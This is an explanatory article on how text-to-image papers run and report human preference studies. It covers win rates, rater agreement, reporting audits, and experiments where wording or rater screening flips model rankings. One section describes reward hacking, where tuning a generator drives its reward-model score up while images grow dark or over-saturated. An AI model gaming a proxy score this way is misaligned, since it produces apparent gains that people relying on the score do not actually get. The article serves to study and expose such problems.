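# Human evaluations in text-to-image research: what papers leave unreported, and whether their results can be reproduced

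## How people judge image generators, and what a preference gain can mean

A text-to-image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Researchers who publish a new generator, or a new way to train or steer an existing one, often claim that people prefer its pictures. They support this with a human study, in which raters choose between images or score them, and report the result as a number such as a 58% win rate. That number can reflect better pictures, but it can also have several other causes. To tell them apart, readers need to know something about how generators work, how raters judge images, and how some teams now train generators on predictions of human preferences.

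Many current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps guided by the prompt. The seed is the number that fixes the noise. The same model, settings, prompt and seed produce the same picture, and a new seed produces a different one. Some seeds also produce better pictures than others. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) compares seeds using FID, an automatic measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones (lower is better). The best seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97. According to *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), some seeds also get the number and position of objects right more often. A team can therefore improve its results by choosing seeds, without changing the model.

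Automatic measures like FID cost far less than human ratings, but they can rank generators differently. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) had people rate pictures from four generators. CogView2 had the best FID but came third for realism.

### One study, from prompts to win rate

*EPIC* (2026) introduces a method that checks a picture against the requirements in its prompt, then edits or redraws it when a check fails. Its human study used all 200 prompts in DrawBench, a public list of difficult prompts. For each prompt, the study paired EPIC's final image with the final image from each of four competing systems, one of which was the underlying generator on its own, for a total of 800 pairs.

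Twenty-five unpaid volunteers judged the pairs in 40 sessions of 60 pairs each. Every pair appeared in three different sessions, but some volunteers did more than one session, so a pair's three judgments may not have come from three different people. Raters saw the images side by side in random order, without the names of the methods. They chose which image had the better visual quality and which fitted the prompt better, and could answer "tie" to either question.

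The team then counted wins (W), ties (T) and losses (L), and gave half credit for a tie:

preference = (W + 0.5 × T) / (W + T + L)

Against the underlying generator, EPIC scored 51.3% on quality (95% interval 47.7% to 55.0%) and 54.1% on fit to the prompt (50.1% to 58.0%). The team calculated these intervals by randomly resampling whole prompts many times, because three people's judgments of the same pair are not independent. After a correction for testing four rivals, none of the differences was statistically significant. The paper correctly notes that this does not prove the methods are equal.

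A win rate can change substantially depending on how ties are counted. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) presents StruPO, a program that rewrites a prompt before it reaches the generator. Fifteen raters compared it with an older rewriter, Promptist, on 2,000 prompts. StruPO won 721, tied 738 and lost 541 by majority vote on which image kept closer to the user's prompt. Its win rate is 57.1% if ties are left out, 36% as a share of all prompts, and 54.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The last figure is close to the 54.8% that the team found when it showed the same pairs again without a tie option.

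A win rate also depends on the opponent. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026) reports each model's win rate against images drawn from the two other models in the study. Any two of these rates need not add up to 100%, and neither is a head-to-head result.

### Comparing and scoring

All of these studies use pairwise comparison, in which the rater picks the better of two images. The main alternative is absolute rating, in which the rater scores one image on a scale, usually from 1 to 5.

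Comparing two pictures is easier than rating them, because two raters may mean different things by a 4 and still agree on which picture is better. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both ways. For each method, they turned each expert's answers into a ranking and computed Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and 0 when there is no overall agreement. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The size of the gap may differ for crowdworkers judging generated images.

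Comparisons lack a fixed scale. Otani and colleagues point out that an image can win because it is good or because its opponent is weak, and that a win over last year's model is hard to compare with a win over this year's. They therefore chose absolute rating, although they expected noisier answers. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) also object that a comparison does not show which aspect of a picture decided the choice, and that the number of possible pairings grows with the square of the number of models.

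### Agreement beyond chance

Raters disagree with either method, and a reader needs to know how much. The obvious measure is the share of images on which two raters give the same answer, but this overstates their agreement, because some answers match by chance. Suppose two raters each say "yes, this fits the prompt" to 85% of images, independently and without looking at them. Both say yes to 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of images and both say no to 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5% by chance.

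Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is the amount that chance would produce, here 25.5%. If the two raters disagree on 20% of images, their raw agreement is 80%, but alpha is only 1 − 20/25.5, or about 0.22. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Alpha works for any number of raters and allows missing ratings. On a five-point scale, it can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. Cohen's kappa (for two raters) and Fleiss' kappa (for more) correct for chance in a similar way.

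Measured agreement between raters varies a great deal with the task. Eldesokey and colleagues found an alpha of 0.39 when six trained raters scored images from 1 to 5 for visible defects, and 0.82 when the same raters marked the defective regions with a brush. For StruPO's two questions, Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 and 0.43.

Raters can have a low alpha because their tastes differ, even if they were careful. They can also have a high alpha without judging well, for example if they all choose the more colourful picture.

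### Reward models and overoptimisation

Human studies are slow, so researchers have built reward models as substitutes. These models score images by predicting which ones people prefer, or how well an image fits its prompt. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes several families. HPS, PickScore and ImageReward predict human preference. Other rewards use an object detector to check that the picture contains the things in the prompt, or ask a language model that can process images questions about the picture.

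Reward tuning is further training of a generator so that its images score higher on a reward model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, set out a common recipe. The generator produces a group of images for one prompt, and the reward model scores each of them. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

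It then adjusts the generator to make images with a positive advantage more likely and images with a negative one less likely, and moves on to the next prompts. No person needs to look at any images during this loop.

The score is only a proxy for human judgement. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs in which one image was clean and the other had obvious faults, such as duplicated limbs or two objects melted together. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. A generator can therefore improve its HPS score without producing fewer of these faults.

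Early in training, an image generator's reward score and its quality as attentive people would judge it both rise, because the reward model has captured something real about what people like. Overoptimisation, or reward hacking, is training past the point where the reward score keeps rising but human-judged quality levels off or falls. Wang and colleagues show a run in which the score from one reward model, UnifiedReward, kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. Tuning on a version of HPS gave them over-saturated colours.

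Plotting the reward curve takes almost no extra work, because the training program already computes the score. Each point on the quality curve requires a new human study of a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. If a paper reports only one win rate, readers can't tell whether quality was still rising or already falling, because a generator can be well past its best and still beat the model it started from.

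### Four explanations of a 58% win rate

Suppose a paper reports that raters chose the tuned generator's image over the original's in 58% of comparisons. That result could reflect a real improvement, chance, the selection of favourable prompts or checkpoints, training that exploits the habits of hurried raters, or several of these at once.

A real improvement means that attentive people, shown both models' pictures for a fair range of prompts, would prefer the new model's. This is the conclusion the paper is meant to support, and the case for it depends largely on how well readers can rule out the other three explanations.

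Chance is the easiest explanation to quantify. If raters picked at random, a given model would win at least 58 of 100 comparisons about 7% of the time, but the probability of at least 580 wins in 1,000 is below one in a million. These figures assume independent comparisons, so ten ratings on each of 100 pairs provide much weaker evidence than one rating on each of 1,000 pairs. *DCText* (2025), which presents a method for drawing legible words inside images, reports tests against chance that exclude ties. Its method clearly beat all three rivals on text accuracy, but only one of the three differences in overall image quality was significant.

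The selection of prompts can make an accurate win rate misleading. The StruPO study shows this unusually clearly because it reports results for three sources of prompts. StruPO's win rate against a rival, VisualPrompter, on following the prompt was 57% on prompts from Lexica, 78% on prompts from DiffusionDB and 46% on captions from COCO, excluding ties. A team that had tested on only one source could have reported a narrow win, a large win or a loss, depending on the source.

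Excluding prompts is also a form of selection, even when the paper states its rule. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) dropped any prompt for which either image generator's filter blocked the output, so the win rate covers only prompts for which both models produced an image. Researchers can also select images through their choice of seed, unless they follow a fixed rule. *FOCUS* (2025) uses seed 0 throughout, with one image per method and prompt.

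If a team tests many checkpoints and reports only the best result, the paper can show a gain that is due to chance. Suppose the team saves twenty checkpoints, all no better or worse than the original model, and compares each with the original in a separate study of 100 comparisons. The probability that raters prefer at least one checkpoint in 58% or more of its comparisons is about 75%.

Gains that come from exploiting raters' habits are harder to spot, because the human study seems to confirm them. Suppose raters who earn a few cents per task glance at each pair and click on the brighter picture. A reward model trained on their clicks will give brighter pictures higher scores, and reward tuning will then make the pictures brighter. A study that recruits similar raters will find a real, statistically solid preference for the tuned model, but people who looked for longer might not share it.

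There is some evidence that hurried raters judge images differently. Otani and colleagues gave the same rating task to groups of crowdworkers who had passed different levels of screening. The group with the lightest screening took a median of 12 seconds per task, reached an alpha of 0.11 on realism and gave generated images an average of 3.81 out of 5. Workers with the platform's "Masters" status took 25 seconds, reached an alpha of 0.53 and gave the same images 2.65. The faster group was much more lenient with generated images, but the two groups scored real photographs similarly (4.78 and 4.58). The experiment did not test whether such raters also favour one generator over another.

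The details a study publishes determine which of the four explanations a reader can rule out. Otani and colleagues audited 37 papers in 2023 and found that many of these details were missing.

### Repeating a study, reproducing its conclusion, checking its arithmetic

Readers can check a study's arithmetic from the paper alone. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with ten raters and 300 prompts, and reports win rates against seven rivals, including 76.34%, 61.29% and 79.57%. No whole number out of 300 or 3,000 gives 76.34%, but 71 out of 93 does, and all seven figures fit counts out of 93. Dropped ties or excluded answers could explain this, so it doesn't prove a mistake, but the percentages rest on a different count from the one the description suggests.

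Repeating a study means carrying out its procedure again with new raters. The repeat reproduces the study's conclusion if a new team follows the published description and reaches the same verdict, even if the figures differ. Suppose raters in the original study preferred the new model 58% of the time. If the repeat gives 55%, and chance is still an unlikely explanation, it has reproduced the conclusion that people prefer the new model. If it gives 51%, with a confidence interval that includes 50%, it has not reproduced that conclusion.

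A successful repeat is good evidence that the original result wasn't due to chance, but much weaker evidence against the other explanations. A new team that reuses the original prompts and checkpoint keeps any bias in how they were selected, and if it recruits similarly hurried raters, it will probably find the same preference for brighter pictures.

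## Audits of published papers

To audit a set of papers, researchers list the details that a human study ought to report and count how often each one appears. The count measures reporting rather than the quality of the studies, since a team may have screened its raters carefully without mentioning it. But readers have only the paper to go on, so if it leaves out who the raters were, they can't rule out that the raters hurried.

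### Twenty human studies of image generators

Otani and colleagues searched the 2017 to 2022 proceedings of three computer vision conferences (CVPR, ICCV and ECCV) for "text to image", then added papers that they describe only as "recent successors". Of the 37 papers on their list, 26 come from the three conferences and 11 from elsewhere, mostly preprints. The additions include the papers that introduced DALL-E, GLIDE, Imagen and Parti, which were some of the best-known generators of those years.

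Seventeen of the 37 papers contain no human evaluation and rely on automatic measures such as FID. The other 20 all give the question raters answered and the answer options, and 18 give the number of items. Only 11 give the number of raters, five give the instructions, and four give the number of ratings per item. Three report using crowdworkers, and the other 17 do not report where their raters came from. Three state the pay, two state what qualifications raters needed, and none reports agreement between raters.

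The number of ratings per item is probably the most serious omission for anyone checking a win rate. With one rating for each of 100 pairs, a 58% win rate has a 95% interval of about 48% to 68%. Ten ratings per pair would narrow it to about 55% to 61% if the ratings were independent, but would not narrow it at all if the ten raters always agreed.

A reader needs both the number of ratings per item and the agreement between raters. Four of the 20 papers reported the number, and none reported the agreement. Some may have published their own intervals or raw ratings, either of which would also be enough, but Otani and colleagues did not count how many did.

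The missing information about raters matters because screening can change the scores, as it did in Otani and colleagues' own experiment. Readers of the 17 papers that name no source for their raters can't tell whether they were crowdworkers, students or people from the authors' laboratory, or how anyone screened them.

The audit also recorded what the 20 papers asked raters. Eighteen asked about overall quality and 14 about relevance to the prompt, so six did not ask whether the image matched the text, which is odd for studies of text-to-image generators. Two asked about something else, such as whether objects were in the right place. Ten papers had raters choose the best of two or more images, nine had them rank several, and three used a numeric scale. These counts total 22, so at least one paper used more than one method. Comparing headline percentages across papers therefore often means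 comparing answers to different questions.

Otani and colleagues also criticize the interfaces, but give no counts. The CogView2 study showed every image at 256 by 256 pixels, while two other studies mixed resolutions. Some studies put a real photograph next to the generated images for reference. Any of these choices could affect the result, and papers often don't report them.

### How much the counts can support

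Twenty papers is a small number. Even if they were a random sample from a large literature, finding none that reports agreement would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, p, a random sample of 20 would contain no such paper 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^20 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Four of the audited papers reported the number of ratings per item, which gives a 95% interval of about 6% to 44% for the share of all papers that report it. This is enough to conclude that most papers leave the number out, but not to tell whether one in ten or one in three reports it.

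The papers were not a random sample, though, and the interval does not account for that. Otani and colleagues give no rule for choosing the eleven additions. Papers from large laboratories might describe their human studies better than the average conference paper, because the laboratories have more staff, or worse, because fame makes reviewers lenient. Readers cannot check this because the totals do not separate the additions from the conference papers.

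Otani and colleagues also do not say how many people read the 37 papers, or how often two readers agreed about what a paper reported, although they criticise other papers for leaving out agreement. This hardly matters for most details, such as the number of raters, which a paper clearly gives or omits. It matters more for instructions, because one reader might accept a single sentence as enough and another might not. The supplement names every paper but gives only totals for the details, so a second team would have to reread the papers to check the totals.

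A bigger limitation is the papers' age. Eighteen of the 37 date from 2022, and the rest are older. None of their titles mentions reward tuning, which trains a model to score well on a prediction of human raters' judgments. The closest method on the list is LAFITE, whose training partly optimised the score of CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text. The counts therefore describe how researchers reported human studies of an earlier generation of models, when most teams did not use reward tuning.

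No known audit covers text-to-image papers from 2024 to 2026. Some recent papers clearly report their human evaluations better than those on Otani and colleagues' list. For example, the 2026 study of the prompt rewriter StruPO reported Fleiss' kappa for both of its questions, so the share of current papers that report agreement between raters is above zero. Any more precise estimate has to rely on evidence from neighbouring fields.

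### Video and speech papers

The most closely related field is video generation. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 89 papers published since 2016, including papers from major conferences and journals and popular papers from elsewhere. Forty-four used only automatic measures. The other 45, about half, included a human study, a similar share to that in the text-to-image audit.

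Two of the papers, or about 4% if 45 is the right total, used agreement between raters to check the quality of their data. This is consistent with the zero out of 20 for image papers. Nine papers showed details of the interface, but none shared its code. Zhang and colleagues add, without giving numbers, that many papers leave out how many raters took part, where they came from and what they earned.

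Most of these teams recruited raters themselves, often from their own laboratories, instead of using crowdworkers. Only eight papers describe training these raters with instructions or examples. Image studies may have the same problem, since many don't say where their raters came from. Colleagues probably won't rush through the task for a small payment, but they may recognise the team's model or want it to win.

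Ten of the studies asked raters only which video they preferred overall, while some split quality into as many as 16 aspects. Nearly 70% used comparisons, and 17 papers used three-point or five-point scales.

The speech audit, *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS* (Chiang, Huang and Lee, 2023), has much stronger evidence. It examines papers on speech synthesis, in which a program reads text aloud. The usual human study in this field is a mean opinion score test, in which listeners rate each recording from 1 to 5 and the team averages the ratings. The audit covers all 80 speech-synthesis papers that reported such a test at INTERSPEECH 2022, a large conference. Its counts therefore have no sampling error as a description of that conference, although other conferences and years may differ.

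Of the 80 papers:

- 72 did not say how many recordings each listener rated
- 68 did not say how they selected qualified listeners or dealt with invalid answers
- 62 did not name the platform they used to recruit listeners
- 51 did not say how many listeners rated each recording
- 51 did not include any instructions
- 22 did not say how many recordings they tested

Chiang and colleagues found that about a third of the 80 papers they reviewed left out the number of listeners. They concluded that none of the papers gave enough detail for someone else to repeat the test under the same conditions.

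The image audit does not include the number of items per rater, which is at the top of that list. If one crowdworker supplies half of the ratings, the result largely reflects that person's taste, and the many other participants make the study look broader than it was.

The speech papers also show that naming a standard method gives readers little information about how a test was run. Many of them reported only that they had run a mean opinion score test, which is still more specific than "we conducted a user study." Published recommendations for these tests call for whole-point steps, but nine of the papers used half points, and the instructions that papers included sometimes differed from the recommended ones.

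### How authors choose their prompts

None of these three audits counted how many papers explain how they chose their inputs. Otani and colleagues checked whether a paper gave the number of items, so a paper that reports 100 prompts meets that criterion whether the authors drew them at random from a public list or picked them after looking at the pictures. Yet prompt selection can change a win rate greatly, as it did for StruPO.

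Zhang and colleagues report that video papers took their prompts from very different sources, that the number of prompts could vary by a factor of several dozen between studies, and that many studies used fewer than 100 samples per model. Otani and colleagues say the same of many image papers and cite five examples. Small sets make selection easier, since a person can look through 50 candidate prompts in an afternoon and drop the ones that make a model look bad. A small set is also more likely to favor a model by chance.

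The most useful evidence comes from style transfer, in which a program repaints a photograph in the style of another image. In *Evaluation in Neural Style Transfer*, Ioannou and Maddock (2024) reviewed how researchers test these methods, excluding text-to-image techniques. For artistic styles, they found no agreement on which photographs or paintings to use, how many, or what they should depict. They warn that each team could be choosing images that favour its own method, but they do not show that any team did, which would be hard to establish from the papers alone.

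The first paper on photorealistic style transfer, where the result should still look like a photograph, came with a test set of 60 photographs and 60 style images in 2017. Several later teams used the same set in their own human studies. A team that uses a whole public set cannot pick favourable images from it, but teams can still use only part of a set or choose the most favourable of several. Text-to-image researchers can do both, because they have several public prompt lists, such as DrawBench and PartiPrompts, and nothing obliges them to use a list in full.

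Other details varied as much in style transfer as elsewhere. Studies had between 10 and 220 participants, and a few papers gave only the total number of votes. Teams compared their method with one to eleven others. Some showed raters the original photograph and painting, and others did not. In an earlier study by Ioannou and Maddock, with only 20 participants, hiding the originals significantly changed the answers. Ioannou and Maddock also want papers to report statistical significance.

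A study can be impossible to check if it doesn't report how its images were chosen. Bylinskii, Herman and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Better User Studies in Computer Graphics and Vision*, describe a 2021 psychology paper by Gangadharbatla, which concluded that people cannot accurately identify art made by AI. The study compared computer-generated images with a few existing artworks, which crowdworkers viewed at low resolution. According to Bylinskii and colleagues, the paper does not report which sets of images it used, so readers can't tell whether the artworks were typical or were abstract pieces that would be easy to mistake for a computer's work. Newspapers nevertheless reported that AI could make art as well as humans.

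Bylinskii and colleagues recommend drawing the images at random, except where a study needs to cover particular kinds of scene, and stating the selection criteria in the paper. They do not count how many papers already do this. Someone could get that count with fairly little work by checking each of the 20 papers on Otani and colleagues' list for the source of its prompts and the rule for choosing them.

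### Text-generation papers from 2024 and 2025

The best evidence on recent practice comes from research on programs that write long texts, such as summaries, dialogue and stories. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) began with 9,172 papers from computational linguistics conferences held between 2023 and 2025. They used keywords and three language models to narrow these to 1,891 that seemed to use human raters on long generated texts. They then read a sample of 356 papers from six conferences in 2024 and 2025 and excluded 72 that did not qualify, which left 284.

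Five people coded these papers against 20 yes-or-no criteria. The published proportions match a total of 282 papers rather than 284, a difference too small to matter.

| Detail reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Qualities that raters judged | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Some information about who the raters were | 71% |
| Reasons for judging those qualities | 52% |
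| Instructions or guidelines for raters | 52% |
| Agreement between raters | 46% |
| Recruitment platform | 35% |
| How the team resolved disagreements | 30% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Picture or code of the interface | 28% |
| Earlier work cited as a reason for judging those qualities | 26% |
| Steps to ensure the quality of ratings | 22% |
| Limitations of the human study | 18% |
| Number of items behind the agreement figure | 17% |
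| Rules on who could take part | 14% |
| Ethics review | 11% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 10% |
| Filtering of the collected ratings | 6% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

The median paper met seven of the 20 criteria. Only five papers met more than 13, and none met all 20. Some criteria don't apply to every study. For instance, a team that settles each disagreement by discussion may not need to report agreement. Mei and colleagues still expect most studies to meet about 15 or 16.

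A paper counted toward these rates if it gave any information on a point, however little. For example, a paper that said its raters were "students" counted as having described them. The share of papers with enough detail to repeat the study must therefore be lower than the rates in the table.

No paper in the sample set its number of items with a power analysis, which estimates how many judgments a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Among papers that reported the number of items, the median was 170 and the range was 10 to 23,040. The most common number of raters was three, followed by two. With 170 independent pairwise comparisons, a 58% win rate has a 95% interval of about 51% to 65%, so a typical study of that size could barely distinguish such a gain from no gain. Only one paper in ten reported any measure of spread or uncertainty from which readers could judge this.

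Unlike Otani and colleagues, Mei and colleagues tested their own coding. Before the main work, three of the coders read five papers, and the team compared their answers with those the two lead authors had agreed on. The answers matched on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.51, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 61% agreement. A sample write-up later in the paper gives 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same test, with no explanation of the difference. After the trial, each coder worked alone on a separate batch, and one of the lead authors spot-checked 105 of the other coders' papers.

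A kappa of about 0.5 on five papers is modest support for a table with 20 rows. The mid-range percentages could easily be off by several points. The low ones are unlikely to be much too high, because if coders had wrongly ticked a criterion for one paper in ten, its rate could hardly have been 6%, let alone zero. They could be too low if coders overlooked details, which is plausible because a fifth of the papers describe their human study only in an appendix. But coders would have had to miss a criterion in a great many papers for a true majority to be recorded as 10%.

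Reporting does not seem to have improved over the three years, though the comparison could have missed a modest improvement. To compare the years, Mei and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, code all 1,891 papers, and they used only the questions on which it matched human coders more than 75% of the time. A model can pass that threshold without reliably detecting details that few papers report. GPT-4o-mini was right about ethics review in 88% of test papers, but only 11% of papers report one, so a program that always answered "no" would have done about as well.

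A clearer change is that fewer papers use human raters. Among the papers on long texts, the share with a human study was 61% in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025, according to the language models' classification. Language models now often do the judging instead, and some human studies mainly check whether the automatic judge agrees with people. Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in reporting among those studies. Reward models for images also depend on human ratings, so a badly described set of ratings can affect work beyond the paper it was collected for.

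The text audit's 20 criteria do not include how many people judged each item or how authors chose their test inputs, although the coders did note the number of judges. Both gaps are also a problem in image studies.

Six details appear in at least two of the audits in a form that allows a rough comparison:

| Detail reported | Image generation, 2017–2022 (20 papers) | Speech synthesis, 2022 (80 papers) | Text generation, 2024–2025 (282 papers) |
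|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 90% | 73% | 85% |
| Number of raters | 55% | about two thirds | 77% |
| Instructions | 25% | 36% | 52% |
| Source of raters | 15% | 23% | 35% |
| Ratings per item | 20% | 36% | no published rate |
| Agreement | 0% | not counted | 46% |

The audits' definitions differ slightly, and with only 20 image papers, most of the gaps could be partly due to chance. The gap in how often papers report agreement is too large to explain that way. If 46% of image papers had reported it, a random sample of 20 would include none that did about four times in a million. Either the field or the years must account for the difference, and the audits don't show which. Otani and colleagues note that researchers who work on generated text have studied human evaluation extensively, which suggests that the field explains at least part of it. If so, the text-generation rates are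 probably optimistic for text-to-image papers today.

### Why the details go missing

Limited space is one reason papers leave out details of their human evaluations, but not a very good one. To demonstrate this, Mei and colleagues fitted most of the essential details of their own coding study into a single paragraph.

Bylinskii and colleagues blame peer review. At SIGGRAPH 2008, a leading computer graphics conference, only 3 of 103 papers included a human evaluation. Crowdsourcing then made such studies cheap and quick, and reviewers came to expect them. They say many teams now run a study as an afterthought or because a reviewer asked for one, and few reviewers check whether the results are meaningful. They cite a 2022 submission to the machine learning conference ICLR that received two very negative reviews, partly because it had no user study. The paper described a software library that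 already had thousands of users. The conference eventually accepted it and rebuked the reviewers.

Most of this comes from the experience of a few researchers, largely at Adobe, and one case proves little about reviewing in general. But the explanation fits the counts fairly well. Papers usually report enough for a reader to understand the results table, such as the qualities judged and the number of items, but tend to omit the details needed to question it. If reviewers ask only whether there is a user study and whether the new method won, authors have little reason to write more.

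Bylinskii and colleagues conclude that running no study is better than running a perfunctory one, though many reviewers would resist this. They seem right about studies whose authors can't say who judged what. A win rate reported without such details takes the place of evidence in the paper, and later papers may cite it as evidence.

Reporting rules have not solved the problem where publishers have tried them. IEEE publishes the proceedings of the data visualisation conference IEEE VIS and has requirements for reporting research with human participants. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (2026) audited statements about ethics approval and informed consent, and found that 63.9% of the papers at the 2024 and 2025 conferences broke these requirements. Such a statement takes a sentence or two, far less work than describing how a team screened its raters. Conferences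 on language processing have introduced checklists, but Mei and colleagues point out that authors fill these in themselves and reviewers rarely check the answers.

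## Experiments that change the design of a study

The audits count missing details but don't show whether those details matter. Leaving out the raters' instructions would be harmless if every reasonable way of running a study led to the same winner. A few teams have checked this by keeping the pictures, videos or recordings the same and changing the question, the raters, the prompts or the number of ratings. Some changes affected only how well the raters agreed, while others changed which model won.

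### The question and the answer options

Otani and colleagues tested two versions of a rating form on the same 200 images, half generated by Stable Diffusion and half real photographs. Both versions asked for scores from 1 to 5 for realism and for fit to the prompt. The first used general wording like that in many studies, with a question about quality and the usual labels. The second asked whether the image looked real or AI-generated, and its labels for fit described how much was wrong, such as "a few minor discrepancies". With the second version, agreement between raters (alpha) rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for fit.

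Agreement on realism probably rose partly because raters were asked a different question. They judged whether a picture was a photograph, which has a right answer, rather than its quality, which is a matter of taste. Half of the pictures in this test were photographs, so the new wording might help less in a study that compares two generators and includes no photographs. The rise in agreement on fit is easier to credit to the wording, although 0.26 is still low. Otani and colleagues published only the agreement from this test, not the scores, so we can't tell whether the new wording would change a ranking.

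In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked at model rankings. They generated images from 2,000 prompts with four models (Imagen, Muse, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5) and used four methods to collect judgments of how well the images matched the prompts. Raters scored an image from 1 to 5, judged the match word by word, answered yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a cat?", or compared two models' images side by side. The team counted one model as better than another only if the difference was significant at p < 0.001.

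Half of the prompts came from existing collections. On those, none of the six pairs of models had the same result under all four methods. All three pairs that included Imagen had opposite winners under different methods:

| Models compared | Word by word | Score from 1 to 5 | Yes-or-no questions | Side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen and Muse | Muse | no clear winner | no clear winner | Imagen |
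| Imagen and SDXL | SDXL | SDXL | no clear winner | Imagen |
| Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Imagen | Imagen |

The ranking of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen reversed by clear margins depending on the rating method. On a scale from 0 to 1, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.86 to Imagen's 0.74 when raters judged single words, but 0.76 to Imagen's 0.84 when they answered questions. A team that wanted to promote either model could choose the method that favored it and truthfully report a highly significant win.

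Some of the conflict comes from flaws in particular methods. For the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it", the yes-or-no method asked whether there were cars, so it gave only about half marks to pictures that raters using the other methods considered nearly perfect. Wiles and colleagues also blame prompts that are hard to judge because they need special knowledge (a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink) or are vague ("a futuristic sculpture"). They don't say which method is correct, and there may be no general answer.

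Agreement also varied with the method. Alpha ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 for single words, from 0.57 to 0.75 for yes-or-no questions and from 0.36 to 0.78 for the five-point scale. Agreement was lowest for side-by-side comparison, with an alpha below 0.5 in 6 of 12 cases. Art experts in the study by Zhao, Lin and colleagues agreed better when comparing paintings than when scoring them, but that study measured agreement between whole rankings, each of which pooled many comparisons by one expert. Single votes are noisier, especially when two models' pictures for the same prompt are about equally good.

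A speech experiment by Chiang and colleagues shows how much instructions can matter. They used the same 200 clips in more than ten listening tests. The clips covered 50 sentences, each recorded by a human and generated by three speech programs (Tacotron2, FastSpeech2 and VITS). Four of the tests differed only in their instructions, and each had a separate group of listeners from the United States.

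Three of the four versions of the test asked listeners how natural the speech was, but they ranked the systems differently. With a bare question and one-word labels, VITS came first, at 3.40 out of 5. When the labels also described degrees of naturalness, Tacotron2 came first with 3.23 and VITS scored 3.14. When the instructions also told listeners to consider fluency, prosody, intonation, distortion and noise, VITS came last with 2.95, just behind FastSpeech2. The fourth version asked only about distortion, and VITS won easily with 3.98. If a paper reports only that it used a mean opinion score test, the test could have been any of these four.

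### The raters

The full results of Otani and colleagues' screening experiment show which requirements made a difference. The team posted the task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and collected three ratings for each image. They used the same mix of 200 images and the more specific wording. Workers in every group were adults who had agreed to see possibly offensive content. "Experienced" workers had also completed more than 5,000 tasks, with at least 99% approved.

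| Further requirements | Median seconds per task | Alpha, realism | Alpha, fit | Realism, Stable Diffusion | Realism, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 12 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 3.81 | 4.78 |
| Experienced, in an English-speaking country | 16 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 2.83 | 4.43 |
| Experienced, in an English-speaking country, passed a short test | 20 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 2.71 | 4.32 |
| "Masters" status only | 25 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 2.65 | 4.58 |

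Most of the fall in Stable Diffusion's score, from 3.81 to 2.83, came with the location requirement. At the same step, the gap between photographs and generated images widened from 0.97 to 1.60 points, and it reached 1.93 with the Masters group. The group selected by a 99% approval rate had the worst agreement in this experiment, though a paper that reported only that filter would sound careful. The test of basic skills improved agreement on fit but not on realism, and it made recruiting much slower.

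Each row is a single batch of 600 ratings, so the smaller differences, such as 0.39 against 0.37, mean little. Chiang and colleagues tested whether screening can also change the ranking of competing speech programs.

The team first compared unscreened listeners with listeners who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate. The two groups gave almost identical scores. Both rated FastSpeech2 slightly above Tacotron2, and the screened group gave VITS the same score as human speech. The team then gave 90 screened workers a listening test with ten pairs of clips, each with one human and one synthetic voice. More than half of the workers did not consistently prefer the human voice, and only 29 got more than 70% right. When these 29 did the original task, they rated Tacotron2 significantly above FastSpeech2, at 3.51 to 3.17, reversing the earlier ranking.

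The test may have contributed a little to that reversal. Four of its ten pairs used FastSpeech2 and three used each of the other programs, which slightly favours listeners who notice FastSpeech2's faults. But British workers who had not taken the test also clearly preferred Tacotron2, while American and Indian workers rated it and FastSpeech2 about equally.

The ratings also depended on where the team recruited listeners. American listeners on Mechanical Turk rated human speech only 0.08 points above VITS. The difference was a full point on Prolific, a recruitment site with stricter identity checks, and 0.30 points among students at the team's own university. Anyone who read only the Mechanical Turk result would conclude that VITS nearly matched human speech.

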